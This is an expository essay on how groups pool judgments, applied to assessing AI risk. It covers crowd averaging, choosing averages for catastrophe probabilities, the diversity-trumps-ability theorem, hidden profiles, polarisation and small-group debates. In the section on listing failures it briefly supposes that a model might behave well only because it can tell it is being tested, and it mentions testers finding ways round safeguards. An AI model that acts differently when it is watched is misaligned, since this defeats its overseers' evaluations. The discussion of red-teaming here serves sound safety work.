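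When students saw others' estimates, their answers converged, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The range of answers narrowed in a way that left the truth nearer its edge, and the students became more confident. Anyone who judged how much the group knew by how narrow the range was would have been misled.

But "undermine" is a little strong for this result. The identity implies that if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error falls by the same amount as the variance. Seeing each other's answers made the students' own estimates more accurate on average, but it didn't improve the crowd's average, and it made the spread of answers a poor guide to uncertainty.

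Estimize is a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), its consensus, or average forecast, was more accurate 64 per cent of the time when users could not see others' forecasts. Seeing others' forecasts made individual forecasts better but the consensus worse, especially when influential users forecast early. Estimize changed its platform in 2015 to hide other users' forecasts.

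Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable result in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Everyone in some groups of forty had the same number of contacts, and in other groups one person had far more than the rest. Participants saw the average answer of their contacts and could revise their own twice, while control groups revised without seeing other people's answers.

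In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, yet the error of the group's mean also fell, by about 10 per cent, apparently because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less and the others moved towards them. In the networks with a central person, influence did not reliably improve accuracy. The error of the mean fell by 43 per cent when the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. Becker's later experiment on financial forecasts did not reproduce the improvement in the group mean, although individuals again became more accurate.

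Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In laboratory experiments by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), networks with central influencers performed poorly even when participants' private information was accurate.

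Public discussion of AI probably resembles the centralised networks, since a few laboratory heads and well-known researchers reach almost everyone who follows the subject. An organiser cannot undo that, but can collect each person's estimate privately before showing them anyone else's. This preserves whatever variety remains and records how far people disagreed before they influenced each other.

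### A few good judges or the whole crowd

Averaging more people's estimates improves accuracy, but the gains shrink quickly. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll describes asking students to estimate the value of a large water bottle full of nickels. On average, one student's guess was off by $45, the mean of two guesses by $35, and the mean of three by $30. Going from one person to two improved accuracy as much as going from ten to fifty. If a few people provide most of the benefit, choosing them carefully may be better than adding more.

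Choosing the best judge is risky. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about fifty economists in a newspaper survey for late 2005. In the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th for forecasts of economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

A safer method is to rank people by past accuracy and average the estimates of the top few. In their 2012 draft, Mannes and colleagues tried this on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators. The mean of the whole panel had 21 per cent less error than the average economist, and the forecaster who had most recently been the best had 15 per cent less. Averages of the two to ten economists with the best recent records had about 26 per cent less. On laboratory questions, small groups chosen the same way did no better than the whole crowd. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), drew on simulations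 and 90 data sets and recommended averaging about five knowledgeable judges.

*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) compared small groups of American and euro-zone forecasters with the whole crowd in 30 combinations of indicator, region, period and time horizon. Groups chosen by their members' record over the past year had a squared error 16 per cent lower than the whole crowd's on average, and beat it in 87 per cent of cases. Groups chosen by their members' entire past record did no better than the crowd on average.

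The best method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose departure most improved the group's past accuracy, rather than ranking people individually. The remaining group, about ten people out of forty, had a squared error 26 per cent below the whole crowd's. A mediocre forecaster could stay in the group by offsetting the others' mistakes. This is good evidence for the value of diversity, but it favours a selected, diverse group over a large crowd.

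Weighting estimates by past performance requires a track record, which people can build up for capability forecasts but not for the chance of a catastrophe. Huang, Broomell and Golman point out in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that even with a record, no such weighting is guaranteed to beat the simple average, because nobody can measure people's accuracy and biases perfectly. The case for averaging everyone is therefore stronger when an organiser knows less about who judges well.

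### Probabilities of rare catastrophes

Estimates of the probability of a rare catastrophe can differ by factors of thousands, and when they do, the choice of average can matter more than the number of people giving estimates. Suppose five people put the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack at 20, 5, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 per cent. Their mean is 5.2 per cent and their median is 1 per cent. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.16 per cent. A developer that had promised to hold back any model with a risk above 0.5 per cent would hold this one back if it used the mean or the median, but release it if it used the geometric mean.

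The highest answers largely determine the mean, while very low ones can pull the geometric mean down. If the most optimistic person says one in a billion instead of one in a million, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls by three quarters. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean also treats the two outcomes inconsistently. The geometric mean of the chances that the attack does not happen is 94.5 per cent, so the figures for the two outcomes add up to less than 95 per cent instead of 100. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), removes this inconsistency and here gives about 0.17 per cent.

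The right average depends on why people disagree. If each of the five has a different theory of how AI attacks happen, and only one theory is correct but nobody knows which, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean. A theory that implies a 20 per cent risk then contributes 4 percentage points even if the other four imply none. If all five are instead estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels their errors better. Disagreements about AI risk probably arise in both ways.

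Researchers can test which average works for a given kind of question by using questions with known answers. Lorenz and colleagues found that most students guessed low and a few guessed enormously high. When asked how many assaults Switzerland recorded in 2006, the students gave answers with a mean of 135,051, a geometric mean of 6,039 and a median of 4,000. The true number was 9,272. Across the six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21 per cent of the time. On a logarithmic scale the figure was 77 per cent, although the geometric mean was still too low on every question. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports the same lopsided pattern of first estimates across 32 questions.

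These researchers could compare averages because they knew the answers. Nobody can observe the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether it happens, so nobody can check which average is closer to it. The identity does not help either, because it holds for both the estimates and their logarithms. It guarantees that the arithmetic mean is more accurate than the typical estimate on the original scale, and that the geometric mean is more accurate than the typical estimate on the logarithmic scale. An organiser should therefore choose which average to use before seeing the estimates, to avoid picking the one that gives a welcome result.

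Widening the group makes it harder to choose between the mean and the median. If 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 answer "50 per cent" because they have no idea, they add 5 percentage points to the mean but may hardly affect the median. But if three of sixty readers find a real flaw in a risk assessment and raise their estimates from 0.1 to 50 per cent while the others stay at 0.1, the median remains 0.1 per cent and the mean rises to 2.6. An organiser cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the high answers come from people who found something or from people who were guessing.

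## Diverse groups searching for solutions

Voting and averaging both start from answers that people already have. To learn how an AI system might fail, or how to prevent it, people first have to find answers, and one person may be able to continue where another is stuck. The best-known argument that diverse groups are good at this comes from Scott Page, who also named the diversity prediction theorem, and Lu Hong. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they reported that a random team from a varied pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", and Landemore bases much of her case for inclusive democracy on it.

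### The model and its assumptions

In the model, a problem is a finite set of candidate answers, each with a value between 0 and 1. A problem solver is a rule that takes any answer and returns one that is at least as good. A solver's ability is the average value of the answers it returns across all starting points. In a group, one solver improves the answer as far as it can, the next starts from there, and the group stops when no solver can improve the answer.

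The theorem needs more assumptions than popular accounts of it mention:

- Everyone measures the value of an answer in the same way.
- Exactly one answer is best, and no two answers are equally good.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse, and anyone who sees the best answer keeps it. In effect, people recognise every improvement they are offered.
- A solver who gets stuck gains nothing from trying again.
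- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best, someone in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
- People work in sequence, each starting where the last one stopped.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver, and groups can be as large as necessary.

The assumptions about getting stuck and working in sequence together imply that a thousand copies of one solver do no better than one.

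### A worked example

Romaniega gives an example with four answers and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting answer.

| Starting answer | Its value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual. Any number of copies of solver 1 also average 0.75, because they all get stuck at B.

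Together, solvers 2 and 3 do better than that. From A, solver 3 moves to B and solver 2 moves on to C, where both are stuck. They finish at C from every starting point except D, so they average 0.81. Romaniega writes that no group without solver 1 can outperform solver 1 in this example, but this is a mistake, because the weaker pair has a higher average even though it never finds D unless it starts there.

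Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D, going from A to B to C to D. Page's *Making the Difference* calls this kind of gain superadditivity. Solver 3 adds nothing to solver 1, and the two of them still average 0.75, because solver 3 differs only in getting stuck at C, where solver 1 does not. A different way of thinking helps a group only if it makes progress at a point where the others get stuck.

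### What the theorem proves

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Throwing the die fifty times and adding a copy of whichever solver comes up gives the first group. The chance that this group includes all six solvers is above 99.9 per cent, and a group with all six always finds the best answer, because at least one of them can improve on any other answer. Throwing the die 10,000 times and choosing the fifty best solvers from the result gives the second group. About 1,700 of the 10,000 are copies of the best solver, so all fifty chosen will be copies too. Together they do no better than one copy, which by assumption sometimes fails. Hong and Page raise "very likely" to a probability of one by letting both groups grow as large as necessary.

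So the theorem compares a group that includes every relevant kind of solver with what is effectively one person. Hong and Page instead described an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either twenty of the top scorers or twenty at random, and they said their paper gave conditions under which the random twenty would be better. But the top scorers among 1,000 real applicants differ from one another. As Romaniega points out, the theorem compares the single top scorer with a group that already contains enough people to beat that scorer.

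Removing the copies from the four-answer example can reverse the result. If an employer hires solver 1 and tosses a coin to choose between solvers 2 and 3, who are equally able, the pair averages 0.875, compared with 0.854 for a pair chosen at random from all three.

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing a relay team, where a coach obviously picks the fastest runners. Hong and Page showed that logic alone does not guarantee that choosing the best individuals works for every kind of team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) accept the proof but call its conclusion a relatively weak claim about what is possible with very many solvers. They argue that nobody can responsibly infer from it how to compose an actual group of ten or a hundred.

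### From diversity to numbers

Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) write in *Diversity and Democracy* that readers have typically taken the result to favour democracy over rule by experts. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that the intelligence of a democracy depends more on its members' cognitive diversity than on their individual ability. Landemore adds that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody knows which differences in thinking will matter. The easiest way to get the right ones is to include everyone, a step Landemore calls "numbers trump ability". Landemore concludes that when an assembly has to be small, its members should be chosen by lot, because a random sample preserves the variety of the population.

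This argument works only if the useful ways of thinking are fairly common. If one person in 10,000 can take the step that a technical problem requires, a random assembly of 150 has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including such a person. It would need about 30,000 members to have a 95 per cent chance. The theorem avoids this difficulty by letting the group grow until it contains everyone it needs.

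The premise that politics is unpredictable also fits a parliament better than a panel on AI risk. Someone setting up a panel to examine one medical chatbot already knows that it needs people who understand language models, medicine and how patients behave, and can recruit them. Landemore's argument is somewhat stronger for failures that nobody has anticipated, because the organizer can't know whom to recruit for those.

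Landemore also holds that nobody needs to be excluded, because "one more, howsoever uninformed, voice will not pollute the outcome" and will at most delay it. This is true in the Hong-Page model because the model assumes that nobody ever makes an answer worse. Romaniega replaces that assumption with one that allows disagreement. If one person undoes another's change, the discussion ends with the answer they had before the change.

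Suppose a newcomer who wrongly prefers B to C joins solvers 1 and 2 in the example. When the group reaches C, solver 1 may take it to D, or the newcomer may take it back to B, where discussion ends. If the two are equally likely to speak first, the group's average falls from 1 to 0.84, which is still better than solver 1 alone. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, describe a different model in which one well-informed but mistaken dissenter causes a group with a correct majority to become unanimously wrong.

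Romaniega uses the same idea to prove an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". A less varied group in which nobody ever makes an answer worse always finds the best one, while a highly varied group with one member who makes one answer worse sometimes fails to. This conclusion follows almost as directly from its assumptions as Hong and Page's does from theirs, and Romaniega does not claim that it describes society. But it shows that a tiny change to one assumption can reverse the result. Romaniega suggests that the corrected lesson would be to include everyone above some threshold of ability, which is a form of epistocracy. An organiser would then have to measure ability, which raises the same difficulties as weighting votes.

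### Critics and defenders

Thompson's most technical objection is that the theorem was false as published because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. If B and C are equally good, solvers can keep switching between them without getting closer to D. Page replied in 2015 that his book required someone to be able to find a better answer, not just a different one. Romaniega answers that the book does not include this requirement. Either way, the theorem is easy to fix, and the corrected version holds.

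Thompson also charges that the corrected theorem is trivial. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thinks they reflect a poor understanding of how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn has a point, since a simple model can correct a common assumption, in this case that the best team must consist of the best individuals. But Page had also written that the claim was true "just as 1+1=2 is true", and that certainty applies only to the step from the assumptions to the conclusion, not to whether any real committee satisfies the assumptions.

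Landemore suspects a double standard, in which people call results with bleak implications for democracy brilliant and dismiss favourable ones as trivial. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous example of the bleak kind, shows that no method of ranking three or more options by vote can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Romaniega replies that Arrow's conclusion is hard to see in its premises, whereas Hong and Page's is easy to see once someone has written all the premises down.

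A more substantial defence is that even if the model does not describe existing democracies, it can serve as a benchmark that reformers could use to see where a real assembly falls short. Romaniega objects that the assumptions imply unanimous agreement on the best answer, while Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely ends in unanimity. This is less of a contradiction than Romaniega suggests, because an ideal model may leave out things that happen in practice. However, nobody can use such a benchmark to determine whether an assembly that falls short of it would still judge better than a committee of specialists.

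### When skill carries over between problems

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which many of their defenders consider better evidence than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 answers in a circle and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each of the 1,320 possible solvers had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, tried them in turn, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best individual solvers. The random group did better in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 trials.

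Thompson reproduced the effect too but attributed it to randomness. When Thompson built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group. That measure compares solvers' steps position by position, so two solvers with the same three steps count as completely different if they have no step in the same position. Grim and colleagues instead chose groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. Daniel Singer made a similar case against Thompson in a separate paper that year. So diversity does explain the result, if it means the range of methods in a group. This also weakens the case for choosing members by lot, since an organiser who knows which methods exist can cover them better by choosing members deliberately.

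Random groups did well in the simulation partly because there were only 12 possible steps to cover. Ten random solvers with three steps each have, on average, 11.3 of the 12 between them, and Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of such groups had all 12. A group of ten people seems unlikely to have nearly every method relevant to AI risk.

The "best" solvers were also not experts in the ordinary sense. Because the values were random, a solver that did well on one problem was no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made the problems smoother by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining them with straight lines. Success on one problem then began to carry over to others. The best solvers nearly always had a step of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting, and on the smoother problems also a step of 12, which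 can jump across a valley.

Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, groups of the best solvers beat random groups. The margin was small, for example 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the points were six places apart. Random groups regained the lead when more methods were available, which happened with points eight places apart once solvers could choose from 24 step lengths. Random groups also gained on groups of the best solvers when groups were larger, and when everyone searched at once from the best answer so far instead of taking turns. In many settings, groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones beat both other kinds.

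Reijula and Kuorikoski built regular staircases of improving answers into the circle to give skilled solvers a pattern to exploit. High-ability groups did better when groups were small and the staircase needed few different steps. Random groups did slightly better when groups were larger and the staircase needed more kinds of step. They also tested an earlier Hong-Page model, in which an answer is a string of yes-or-no choices and each solver can flip certain combinations of them, and found no systematic difference between random and high-ability groups.

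These simulations involve no people, and the limited evidence from real groups is also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, which uses computer models of choices between two options, reports that earlier research found diversity matters more than ability when people estimate quantities, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to test whether people should build on each other's answers or work separately and keep the best one. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

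Skill in testing AI systems probably carries over, at least in part. Someone who has found ways round one model's safeguards will usually have a good idea of where to start on the next. But a widely used system can fail in areas including medicine, fraud, law, chemistry and family life, so the number of relevant methods is very large. If the simulations apply here, transferable skill and a large number of methods together favour a mixed group over specialists alone or a random sample of the public.

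### Listing failures

All these models assume that when someone offers a better answer, the others can recognize it. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* calls this an "oracle assumption" and argues that it leads Landemore's use of the theorem to underestimate the complexity of political problems. Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on the task.

When a group lists ways an AI system could fail, its members can often check whether a suggestion improves the list by adding a real failure. If someone suggests that a chatbot will give dangerous instructions when asked in a rare language, a tester can try it within minutes, and nobody has to trust the person who thought of it. Likewise, others could easily have checked a test that got through the gap in Anthropic's filters.

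How much outsiders add depends on how much the specialists' lists of possible failures overlap. For example, a system might have 100 possible failures, where each specialist finds the same 35 and five others at random, and each outsider finds ten at random. On average, ten specialists together find about 71 failures, ten outsiders about 65, and five of each about 74. Replacing half the specialists with outsiders therefore makes the list longer, even though each outsider finds only a quarter as many failures as a specialist. If the specialists instead share only 20 failures and each finds 20 others at random, ten specialists find about 95 and the mixed group about 89. An organiser can learn which case applies by asking the specialists to write their lists separately and counting the duplicates.

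Some suggestions are harder to check. If someone suggests that a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested, the obvious test may produce the same good behaviour whether or not they are right. People may also agree that a failure is real but disagree about whether it matters, which violates the assumption that everyone measures value in the same way. Even so, *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) finds that scientists with different standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists with the same standards.

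### Judging whether a system is safe

The theorem does not apply to a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) shows that its assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. Under those assumptions, everyone who starts from the right answer keeps it, and someone must be able to move from the wrong answer to the right one, or the group could get stuck there. But that person would then reach the right answer from both starting points, and the theorem assumes that nobody can.

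With more options, such as a scale of risk levels or a choice of restrictions on release, the assumptions are at least consistent, but people still have to recognise which of two answers is better. If one assessor rates the risk from a model as "low" and another proposes "very low", no quick test will show who is closer to the truth.

A group's chance of settling on the best answer depends heavily on how reliably it recognises improvements. Suppose there are ten answers, ranked from worst to best. At each turn someone proposes the answer just above or just below the current one, with equal probability, and the group accepts it if it judges it to be an improvement. If the group always judges correctly, it reaches the best answer and stays there. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it spends about 89 per cent of its time at the best answer in the long run. At 60 per cent accuracy this falls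 to about 34 per cent, and at 50 per cent, where its judgments are no better than chance, it falls to 10 per cent. More varied proposals would give a group with poor judgment more options, but would not help it choose among them.

Deciding whether a proposal is an improvement is a yes-or-no judgment, so the conditions of the jury theorems apply again. The group needs members who are more likely than not to recognise a better answer, and whose errors do not all come from one source. The argument from diversity therefore still depends on members being competent. They need much more competence when an improvement is hard to recognise than when it is obvious to anyone who sees it. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups solving strategic problems, similarly concludes that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right.

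Part of a safety judgment can still be turned into a search. An organiser can ask people to look for flaws in the argument that a system is safe, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Once someone has found a flaw, recognising it is often much easier than recognising the right level of risk.

When readers find no flaw in a safety argument, that is some evidence that it is sound, and the strength of the evidence depends on who looked. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting the flaw if it exists. If five readers find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 16 per cent. If sixty find nothing, it falls to about 1 per cent. But sixty readers with the same training might all overlook the same flaw, in which case their finding nothing would be little better evidence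 than one reader finding nothing.

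## Pooling evidence through discussion

People judge better when they have more of the relevant evidence, and in a group, others may have some of the evidence each person lacks. Discussion lets them share that evidence, but a vote does not, because a ballot records only a conclusion and not the facts behind it.

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Eleven equally weighty findings bear on the question, seven of them worrying and four reassuring. All three reviewers have read the developer's report, which contains the four reassuring findings and one worrying one. Each also knows two worrying findings that the others don't. Each therefore counts four reasons to release the model and three not to, so all three vote to release it. If they had first told each other everything they knew, each would have counted seven reasons against release and four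 in favour. Giving the better reviewers' votes more weight would not help, because all three votes are wrong.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) used the same arrangement of seven items against four to explain why groups might decide better than any of their members. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile because no member can see the best option until the group pools its information.

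### When only dissenters speak

People in real discussions do not say everything they know. Bauer and Haret built their model of deliberation on the assumption that people speak up when they think the group is making a mistake. The group chooses between options *a* and *b*. There are *m* items of evidence, of which *ℓ* favour *a*, and *a* is by definition the better option because more than half of the items favour it. The discussion then goes as follows:

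1. Each person draws *k* items at random and supports the option that most of them favour.
2. The group takes a majority vote.
3. Everyone who disagrees with the result discloses all their evidence for their own side that is not yet public. Those who agree with it disclose nothing.
4. Everyone adds the new evidence to their own, and the group votes again.
5. The group repeats steps 3 and 4 until everyone agrees or no dissenter has anything new to disclose.

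In Bauer and Haret's example, five items favour *a*, four favour *b*, and three people hold three items each. Two people have two items for *a* and one for *b*, so they vote for *a*. The third has one item for *a* and two for *b*, and is outvoted. This dissenter discloses the two items for *b*. The others now each know of two items for *a* and three for *b*, so they switch to *b*, and the discussion ends because nobody dissents. If no two people started with the same item, the group held all nine, and full disclosure would have shown that *a* was better.

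Nobody in this example lies or reasons badly. The two people who were right had no reason to speak while their view was ahead, and they had changed their minds by the time it fell behind.

In a very large group, the dissenters collectively hold all the evidence for *b*, so the first round of discussion makes all of it public. The outcome then depends on how much evidence each person had seen beforehand. The table applies Bauer and Haret's theorem to a case with 100 items, 60 of which favour *a*. The theorem covers cases where each person has seen an odd number of items, but doesn't settle the outcome at 65 or 67.

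| Items each person has seen | What happens | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | The majority supports *a*, then everyone switches to *b* | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | The majority switches to *b*, then back to *a* | Right |
| 69 to 79 | The majority supports *a* throughout | Right |
| 81 or more | Nobody ever supports *b* | Right |

A person who has heard all 40 items for *b* will still support *a* only if they started with more than 40 items for *a*, which is impossible for anyone who had seen only 39 items. If people start with somewhat more items, a few of them keep supporting *a* and become the new dissenters. They disclose their evidence for *a*, and everyone else returns to supporting it. The general condition for recovery is that each person starts with more items than the total number favouring the worse option.

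When people have seen 39 items each, about 95 per cent of them support *a* before the discussion, and all of them support *b* afterwards. The recovery is also less dependable than the theorem suggests, because the theorem lets the group grow without limit. Someone who has seen 41 items keeps supporting *a* only if all 41 favour it, which would happen to about one person in ten trillion, so a discussion among everyone alive would almost certainly end in error. With 55 items each, about one person in a thousand would keep supporting *a*, and a group of 5,000 would almost certainly include someone who could turn the discussion back towards *a*. Bauer and Haret describe the range in which discussion fails as "perhaps more realistic".

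In the simulations, poorly informed groups did much better when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find than evidence for the worse one. Supporters of the better option then started out in the minority, so they were the ones who spoke.

In this simplified model, agents cannot reject weak evidence or withhold evidence for strategic reasons, and every item counts equally. But the model shows a danger that an organiser can reduce with little effort by asking everyone for their evidence before the first vote, including people who expect to be on the winning side. It also suggests that a public consultation on a risk assessment should allow replies to objections, since a single round of comments may end before anyone has answered the critics.

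### Facts that only one person knows

Experiments on hidden profiles suggest that groups often fail to share information even when they are free to. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. All three candidates had four bad points, but candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When everyone read the full profiles, 83 per cent of groups chose A. In other groups, each student read about only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, though the four students together had the complete profiles. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

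In groups where the descriptions favoured candidate B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before they talked to 75 per cent afterwards, so discussion reinforced the mistake. This happened even though the experimenters had told the students that others might have information they lacked.

One explanation is simple probability. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, however large the group. A fact that everyone knows has a 76 per cent chance of coming up in a group of four and a 99 per cent chance in a group of twelve. Widening a group brings in more private facts, but it also makes the shared ones more likely to dominate the conversation.

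Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on discussions between AI agents, reports that they found groups talked much more about common information than about unique information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups in the meta-analysis were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information. It also notes that larger groups have typically talked longer and spent more of the discussion on shared information, without necessarily bringing out more unique information or deciding better.

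These results do not mean that discussion usually does harm, because experimenters design hidden profiles so that the shared information misleads. In many real decisions, the shared information favors the right choice. The eightfold difference is also between two groups that both talked, not between a group that talked and one that only voted. Nobody knows how many decisions about AI are hidden profiles, but one could arise if every member of a panel has read the developer's published report and only one has seen patients follow a chatbot's bad advice.

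Groups can still judge badly after their members disclose what they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of groups' decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much shared information. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people a written discussion in which the participants had exchanged everything, and hardly anyone found the best option. People judged the new information in a way that suited their first preference. An organiser who circulates every member's evidence should therefore do so before members form an opinion, if possible.

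Initial disagreement may help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 three-person groups in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. Groups whose members initially preferred different options solved hidden profiles more often than groups whose members agreed on a wrong one. Stasser and Titus had expected the same result but did not get it. Among their groups with scattered information, only those that happened to include at least two people who already preferred A chose it.

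The type of question may matter too. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes a murder-mystery experiment based on the idea that groups overlook less unshared information when they believe the evidence is enough to establish an answer. In this respect, a murder mystery resembles diagnosing an AI incident but not estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

A facilitator can also help a group judge better, even without knowing the answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose between candidates for an academic job. Some groups had help from an AI model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 per cent of the unaided groups and 56.5 per cent of the groups with a facilitator.

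It is less clear how the facilitator achieved this. The best candidate had six attributes that only one member knew about, and groups in every condition mentioned fewer than half of these on average. Unaided groups mentioned 1.7, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups in which each member had a private facilitator mentioned 1.9, which was not a statistically significant improvement, yet they were right as often as groups with a shared facilitator. A group counted as correct only if it reached a unanimous vote, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to reach one, so part of the gain may have come from greater agreement rather than more shared information.

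### Discussion among like-minded people

If a group leans one way before a discussion, its members usually lean further that way afterwards. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, gives two main reasons. Members hear mostly arguments for the side the group already favors, and they adjust what they say so that the others will think well of them. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes the effect on probability estimates, using a scale from zero (impossible) to eight (certain). A group whose median is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, and one whose median is three will usually settle on two.

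For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming in groups. The groups in liberal Boulder moved further to the left on all three issues, and those in conservative Colorado Springs moved further to the right. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

Becoming more extreme is not always a mistake, though. Suppose three people each think a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and each then finds evidence that raises the probability to 70 per cent. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knows all of them should put the probability at about 93 per cent, because the odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 343 to 27. If all three people read the same report, the right answer is still 70 per cent. A group that moves from 70 to 93 per cent may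 therefore be pooling evidence properly or counting one source three times. In Colorado, the two cities moved in opposite directions, so wherever the question had a right answer, at least some of the movement must have been away from it.

Polarisation gives no reason to prefer specialists as such. Chicago Booth reports that American federal judges are highly susceptible to it, and a developer's safety team that already believes its model is safe is also a like-minded group. As a remedy, Sunstein proposes mixing people with different reasonable views, but admits that choosing the right mix requires some prior judgment about which views are reasonable. Someone assembling a panel on AI risk would have to decide how many members should expect a catastrophe, and the right number depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

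The main evidence on the other side comes from organised forums. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, varied groups receive briefing materials before they discuss an issue. Sunstein notes that these groups do not systematically polarise, and attributes this to the materials. Citizens' forums on AI usually follow a similar design. Bauer and Haret cite several later works that credit deliberation with reducing polarisation. However, these findings concern how far apart people's opinions are, and a group can become more moderate without becoming more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct hint. It found that in uniform panels, minorities who were right gave way more often than minorities who were wrong, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

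### Several small groups instead of one large one

If discussion pushes groups to extremes, an organiser can use this by running several separate discussions and averaging the results. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this approach in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, with an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Working alone, everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone could revise their own answers.

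The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging four groups' agreed answers gave 49 per cent less error than averaging all 1,400 first estimates. In a follow-up experiment with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of the whole original audience.

Answers to the questions that people did not discuss improved by less than 3 per cent, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement. The researchers also simulated seven simple rules, such as averaging the members' estimates or following the most confident person. The real groups did better than all seven, so they were not simply applying one of these rules. Most of the students in the follow-up said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. Lorenz and colleagues had shown their students only each other's numbers, which may be why social influence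 did not improve the average in that experiment.

Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more varied between groups. Because the groups moved in different directions, their errors partly cancelled when the researchers averaged their answers. Averaging one revised answer from each of five groups gave a more accurate result than averaging the whole audience's first estimates. Answers from only one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the first estimates of five or ten people. The benefit comes from combining several discussions that do not influence one another.

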